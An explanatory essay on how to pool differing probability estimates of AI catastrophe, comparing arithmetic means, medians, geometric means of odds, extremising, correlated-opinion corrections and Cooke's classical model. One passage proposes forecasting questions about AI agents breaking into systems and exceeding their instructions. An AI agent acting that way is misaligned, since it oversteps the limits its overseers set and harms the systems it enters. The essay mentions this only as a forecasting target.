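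80,000 Hours therefore had a reasonable case for giving a lower estimate than the safety researchers did. But Bensinger was right that it should have told readers it was doing so and why, so that they could judge for themselves whether selection explained the gap.

### Reporting two numbers

It would also have helped to know how much of each estimate came from studying the arguments and how much from deferring to other people. A person's **independent impression** is what she concludes from the arguments alone, while her **final belief** also takes other people's opinions into account. *In defence of epistemic modesty* draws the same distinction, using the example of someone who would give a claim 80% on her own assessment but gives it 60% after considering what her peers think.

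If people report only their final beliefs, others will count the same opinion several times. Suppose a researcher's independent impression of the risk is 30%, and four colleagues would each have said 2%. Each colleague averages his figure with hers and reports 16%. A journalist who averages the five published numbers gets 18.8%, whereas the average of the independent impressions is 7.6%. The researcher's opinion has 60% of the weight in the journalist's figure, instead of 20%. The same thing can happen when people move towards a low estimate.

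Deference can also slow a group's learning. A comment under *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes an unpublished simulation in which people take turns guessing a cow's weight. Each guess mixes the person's own observation with the average of the guesses so far. The group approaches the true weight more slowly when people defer more, because early observations keep more influence over the average. If everyone after the first person bases 90% of their guess on the average so far, the first person's observation still makes up about 66% of the average after 100 guesses, compared with 1% if nobody defers.

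Lewis thinks the independent impression is usually more useful to publish, because others can then combine the estimates themselves, and that people should mostly keep the final belief for their own decisions. That works well among researchers comparing estimates. But a minister who asks an adviser how likely an AI catastrophe is wants the adviser's best estimate, so the adviser should give both numbers and say which is which.

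In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, participants made their forecasts before seeing each other's, so the forecasts recorded nearly independent impressions. Participants may still have remembered figures they had read elsewhere. Someone who has heard "10%" on the news for a month can't easily work out what she would have concluded without it, so a newcomer should write down her own estimate before looking up anyone else's.

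## Rules for combining the estimates

A reader with several estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe may still need a single number to act on. Combining estimates by a stated rule is called **pooling**, and the choice of rule can change the result as much as the choice of experts.

To compare the rules, suppose four sources estimate the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100. A reference class gives 0.5%, superforecasters give 2.4%, AI experts give 5%, and a group of newcomers gives 20%. The superforecaster and expert figures are medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, and the other two are invented.

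### Three averages

The **arithmetic mean** is the sum of the estimates divided by their number. Here it is 27.9/4, or about 7.0%.

The **median** is the middle estimate when they are in order. With four estimates it lies halfway between the second and third, at 3.7%.

The **geometric mean of odds** takes more work. Convert each probability to odds, multiply the odds together, and take the nth root, where n is the number of estimates:

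pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

The four odds are 0.00503, 0.0246, 0.0526 and 0.25. The fourth root of their product is 0.0357, which converts back to a probability of about 3.4%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result, so people also call this rule "averaging log odds".

The newcomers' estimate contributes 5 of the 7.0 percentage points in the arithmetic mean, so the mean depends heavily on their weight. The table shows how the mean changes with the newcomers' weight when every other source keeps a weight of 1.

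| Newcomers' weight | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| ½ | 5.1% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The arithmetic mean rises by 7 percentage points from the top row to the bottom, the geometric mean of odds by about 3, and the median by 2.6. The median changes in jumps, staying at 2.4% for any weight below 1 and at 5% for any weight between 1 and 3.

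The rules also differ in how sensitive they are to extreme estimates. If the reference class gave 0.005% instead of 0.5%, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 7.0% to 6.9%, but the geometric mean of odds would drop to 1.1%. If the newcomers said 90% instead of 20%, the arithmetic mean would rise to 24.5% and the geometric mean of odds to 8.0%. The median would be 3.7% in both cases.

### What the averages assume

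Averaging the estimates makes sense if people are judging the same probability from much the same information and their answers differ because of random errors. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) call this the measurement error framework in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity*. Different kinds of average suit different kinds of error.

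The arithmetic mean works well if errors are as likely to add five percentage points as to subtract five. This can't be true of very small risks. If the right answer is 1%, an estimate can be ten points too high but at most one point too low, so the mean tends to come out too high. The geometric mean of odds works well if people are as likely to state three times the right odds as a third of them. The median only requires that about as many people be too high as too low, however large their errors, so it is the safest choice when a few answers may be careless or dishonest. However, it also discards what a well-informed person with an extreme estimate knows.

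Another advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that the order of pooling and updating doesn't matter. Suppose all four sources agree that a new piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of catastrophe. The reader gets 9.7% whether she pools the old estimates and then updates the result, or updates each estimate and then pools them. With the arithmetic mean, she gets 18.4% the first way and 16.2% the second.

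It has also done slightly better in practice. On 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with more weight on recent forecasts, it had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. These differences are small and come from ordinary questions with many forecasters each, so they are only weak evidence about which rule is best for four estimates of an unprecedented event.

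### Extremising

Because different people know different things, the right answer sometimes lies outside the range of their estimates, and no average can fall there.

Suppose two doctors each give a new drug to two patients, and each sees both recover. By Laplace's rule of succession, each doctor gives the next patient a (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 75%, chance of recovery. All three averages of their estimates are also 75%. Someone who knew about all four patients would say (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83%. The averages are too close to 50% because both estimates include the same initial ignorance, and averaging counts it twice.

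**Extremising** corrects for this by pushing the pooled estimate away from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. Satopää and colleagues justify it by imagining an oracle who knows everything that any member of the group knows, and so will usually be more confident than the members' average. They showed that under their model, extremising is more likely to help than to harm unless everyone has the same information. The more diverse the information, the more extremising it takes to match the oracle.

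If the doctors had seen the same two patients, the correct estimate would have been 75%. If they had seen one patient in common and one more each, it would have been 80%. So the right amount of extremising depends on how much evidence the doctors share, which can't be worked out from their estimates alone.

Extremising has a good record on political questions. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested an extremising formula on the forecasts of more than 1,300 experts about 69 events, and it beat several common rules. On the Metaculus questions, however, raising the odds to the power 2.5 left the Brier score about the same and made the forecasts worse on another score that punishes confident mistakes more heavily.

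A more serious problem for rare events is that 50% may be the wrong point to move forecasts away from. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue that a forecast is extreme if it is far from the base rate. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% one, even though it is closer to 50%.

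Suppose two forecasters in Phoenix start from a 10% chance of rain, and each finds separate evidence that raises it to 20%. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2.25, so together they raise the odds from 0.11 to 0.56, or a probability of 36%. Extremising the shared 20% forecast away from 50% would wrongly push it below 20%.

The same choice produces absurd results in the AI illustration:

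- **Away from 50%.** Squaring the pooled odds of 0.0357 gives a risk of about 0.13%, lower than any of the four estimates.
- **Away from the base rate.** Suppose everyone started from the reference class's 0.5%, and the superforecasters, experts and newcomers each found completely separate evidence. Their likelihood ratios would be about 4.9, 10.5 and 50. Multiplying all of them by the starting odds gives about 13 to 1, or 93%.

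Neither figure is credible. The 93% depends on the three groups having separate evidence, but they have read many of the same arguments. The 0.13% depends on treating 50% as a natural starting probability for the end of civilisation.

Lichtendahl and colleagues found that shared information weakens the case for extremising and can reverse it, so that the best combined forecast is closer to the base rate than the average is. They add that experts often share information because they use similar models or had similar training. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden proved that, when the base rate is known, averaging the forecasts and then moving the result away from the base rate by a fixed factor gives a better guarantee than any rule that ignores the base rate. This result, which is also in Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), holds only if, roughly, each additional forecaster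 adds less information than the one before.

An example from the online debate about these rules shows why it matters how people arrived at their estimates. A dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, one card each, and the king wins. The first player looks at her card and says the third player has a 50% chance of winning. The second looks at his and says the same. Neither would say so while holding the king, so the third player must have it, and the right estimate is 100%. Someone who knew only the two numbers could not work this out.

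There is no agreed base rate for AI catastrophe, and nobody has measured how much information the groups share, so a reader is better off not extremising at all.

### Opinions from the same source

A group whose members share the same information should also get less weight, because averaging can't remove a mistake that ten newcomers all took from the same book.

Suppose n people's estimates have errors with the same variance v, a measure of how widely the errors spread, and each pair of errors has a correlation of r. If r is 0, one person's error tells you nothing about another's, and if r is 1, everyone makes the same error. The variance of their average is

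v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent estimates has a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent opinions the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten newcomers with r = 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. Recruiting more would hardly help, because m approaches 1/r as n grows, and 1/r is only 2 here.

The correction makes a large difference. If the 20% in the illustration is the view of ten newcomers, and the reader counts each of them separately and every other source once, the arithmetic mean is 16%, the geometric mean of odds is 12%, and the median is 20%. If she gives the newcomers a combined weight of 1.8, these fall to 9.2%, 4.7% and 5%.

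She should apply the same correction to the other groups. A hundred AI experts with r = 0.5 are worth only about two independent opinions, barely more than the ten newcomers' 1.8. So a group's size is a poor reason to give it a large weight, and the accuracy of its members matters more. If a newcomer's errors have four times the variance of an expert's, each of the newcomers' independent opinions deserves a quarter of the weight, which reduces the group's total to about 0.45, close to the ½ row in the table.

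One weakness of the formula is that r describes errors, and nobody can observe anyone's error about 2100. Agreement between two people isn't enough to estimate r, because they may both be right. Readers have to guess r from what they know about the group, such as whether its members read the same works, talked to one another or saw one another's numbers.

Satopää and colleagues derived the same expression from a model in which N experts each know the same amount and every pair shares a fraction λ of that knowledge. The typical amount of extremising required then includes the factor N/(1 + (N − 1)λ). For ten experts, the factor is 10 if they share nothing, about 1.8 if they share half, and 1 if they share everything, in which case no extremising is needed.

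### Weights from test questions

So far the weights have been guesses. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed what he called the **classical model**, which calculates them from experts' performance. Scientists monitoring the volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat used it from the 1990s, and others have applied it to nuclear accidents and melting ice sheets.

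Each expert answers the questions the organisers care about, along with ten or more test questions from the same field. The organisers know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three numbers, which she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The organisers then score her in two ways.

- **Statistical accuracy** measures how well her stated chances fit the answers. On 20 questions, about one true value should fall below her lowest number, nine in each of the two middle intervals, and one above her highest number. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by luck.
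- **Information** measures how narrow her ranges are. An expert who says that a volcano will erupt some time in the next million years will be right, but she isn't much help.

Each expert's weight is the product of her two scores, or zero if her accuracy is below a cut-off. The organisers then take a weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities.

The accuracy score falls very steeply as an expert's results move away from the ideal. Suppose one expert's four intervals, from lowest to highest, contain 2, 8, 9 and 1 of the true values. That is close to the ideal, and she scores about 0.83. Another expert is overconfident and gets 5, 5, 5 and 5, so half the true values lie outside her ranges. She scores about 0.00014, roughly 6,000 times lower. Narrow ranges couldn't make up for that, so in practice a few experts usually get nearly all the weight.

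A fair test of these weights must use questions that did not help to set them, which statisticians call testing **out of sample**. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, tested the weights this way in 2008 and found no reliable advantage over equal weights. Abigail Colson and Cooke did a larger test in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), with 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. In each study they set the weights using 80% of the questions and scored the result on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen only about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good.

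The combined score in that comparison multiplies statistical accuracy by information, and performance weights scored higher because they gave much narrower ranges. Their statistical accuracy was somewhat lower than that of equal weights. This is a good trade for an engineer who needs a usable range for a pipe's lifetime, but a less attractive one for a government worried about underestimating the risk of a catastrophe.

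The classical model would be hard to apply to AI catastrophe, mainly because it needs test questions on which performance predicts performance on the question of interest. A volcanologist can be tested on past eruptions, but the AI questions with known answers are mostly about progress. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no link to estimates of the risk.

Organisers could write better questions, such as how many times next year AI agents will break into systems outside a test, how much money criminals will steal with AI's help, or how long companies will take to notice that an agent has exceeded its instructions. These questions concern harm and control, and would have answers within a year or two. An expert who did well on them would deserve more weight on whether people can keep control of AI, although we would still be guessing that skill at predicting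 small failures carries over to very large ones.

### People and possible worlds

The choice between averages caused a public dispute in 2022, when the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, offered prizes for essays that might change its estimates of AI risk. One entrant, a health economist, argued that most people concerned about AI were overestimating the risk because they handled uncertainty badly.

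One analysis used Joe Carlsmith's model, in which AI causes a catastrophe only if six things all happen, and a survey of 42 people from online forums about the probability of each step. A computer then generated 5,000 estimates of the risk that people lose control of AI with catastrophic consequences, each time picking one person's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six answers. The geometric mean of the odds corresponded to a probability of about 1.6%, and about half the estimates were under 3%.

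Many of the products were small because a single low answer has a large effect. If all six answers are 60%, the product is 4.7%. If four are 60%, one is 10% and one is 100%, the product is 1.3%. The 100% can't make up for the 10%, because multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged.

A critic replied that the entrant had used the wrong average. The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 numbers was 9.65%, six times the entrant's figure and close to what the foundation already believed. The critic and the entrant favored different averages because they disagreed about what the numbers represented.

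Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 1% of the time and another that lands heads 49% of the time. If somebody draws a coin at random and tosses it, the chance of heads is the arithmetic mean, 25%. Repeating the draw and the toss 1,000 times would produce about 250 heads. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 9%, which is wrong. A person who believed it would turn down a bet that wins $80 on heads and loses $20 on tails, although the bet earns $5 on average.

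The two coins are **possible worlds**, different ways things might be. Each percentage is the correct chance of heads in its world. By the rules of probability, the overall chance of heads is the average of these percentages, weighted by the probability of each world. Toby Ord and his colleagues used the same method to combine the risk if an argument is sound with the risk if it is flawed.

Suppose instead that two people examine the same coin, and one says 1% while the other says 49%. Either or both opinions could be wrong, and no rule of probability determines how to combine them. The geometric mean of odds is reasonable if people's errors multiply, and the arithmetic mean is reasonable if their errors add.

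*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on the same question, has an example that falls between the two. A person who knows nothing about a subject hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another, and doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If she thinks one expert is exactly right and the other is no use, she is in the same position as the person with the bag of coins and should say 5.5%. If she thinks each expert knows something, 3.2% may be better.

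Critics of the geometric mean also warn that one confident mistake can make the combined estimate far too low. Suppose one surveyor says that a holiday cottage has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight, and another says one in a trillion. The geometric mean of their odds is about one in a million, which would make the cottage seem safe. It would still be unwise to sleep there, because the second surveyor could easily be wrong, and in that case the danger is very high.

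The health economist's 5,000 numbers came from people's opinions, but he described each one as a world we might live in. Under that description, the arithmetic mean is the right way to combine them. About 7.6% of the worlds had a risk above 35%, and these alone add at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7%, to the overall risk, so the overall risk can't be 1.6%.

He answered that there were arguments for both averages, and that his main point was about the spread of the numbers. He was right that the spread can matter. Suppose there is about an 18% chance that a bad electrician wired a house. If so, the house has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and otherwise it has a 1% chance, so the overall risk is about 10%. The owner should pay for insurance as if the risk were 10%, but she should also find out who did the wiring. Likewise, if AI is either very dangerous or fairly safe, research that shows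 which could be worth more than a better average.

The 9.65% may be too low because the computer drew the six answers independently. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and two of the steps each have a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying them gives 25%. But the chance that both happen is the average of 81% and 1%, or 41%. If the steps in Carlsmith's model are linked like this, independent draws understate the risk. The entrant acknowledged that his method could not handle such links.

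A better method separates the two kinds of averaging. It first pools different people's opinions about each step within each possible world, using whichever rule seems to fit their errors. It then takes the arithmetic mean over the worlds, weighted by how likely each one is.

### A procedure

None of the rules is best for every purpose, but a reader can avoid the worst mistakes by working in this order.

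1. **Fix the event and the date.** A figure for extinction by 2036 and a figure for AI takeover with no deadline don't belong in the same average. If a source answered a different question, convert its answer and say how, or leave it out.
2. **Collect independent estimates.** Ask people for their own impression before they see anyone else's, and ask for their reasons as well. For published figures, find out whether the person was responding to somebody else's number.
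3. **Group people who share sources.** Put colleagues, co-authors and readers of the same book together, pool the estimates within each group, and treat the group as one or two opinions however many members it has.
4. **Weight the groups by relevant evidence.** Ask what each group has shown that it can judge. AI experts may deserve more weight on how fast AI will advance, and specialists in infectious disease on whether an engineered virus could kill billions of people. Choose the weights before calculating the result, because it is easy to find weights that produce a number one already likes.
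5. **Report the range across rules.** Calculate the arithmetic mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds under several reasonable sets of weights, and publish the inputs so that others can try their own.

In the illustration, the last step gives estimates from 1.8% (the geometric mean of odds without the newcomers) to 9.6% (the arithmetic mean with the newcomers counted twice). A precaution worth taking at a risk of 1% is justified under every rule in the table. A more expensive one, worth taking only above 5%, is justified under some rules but not others, so a government considering it should first examine why the newcomers estimate 20%.
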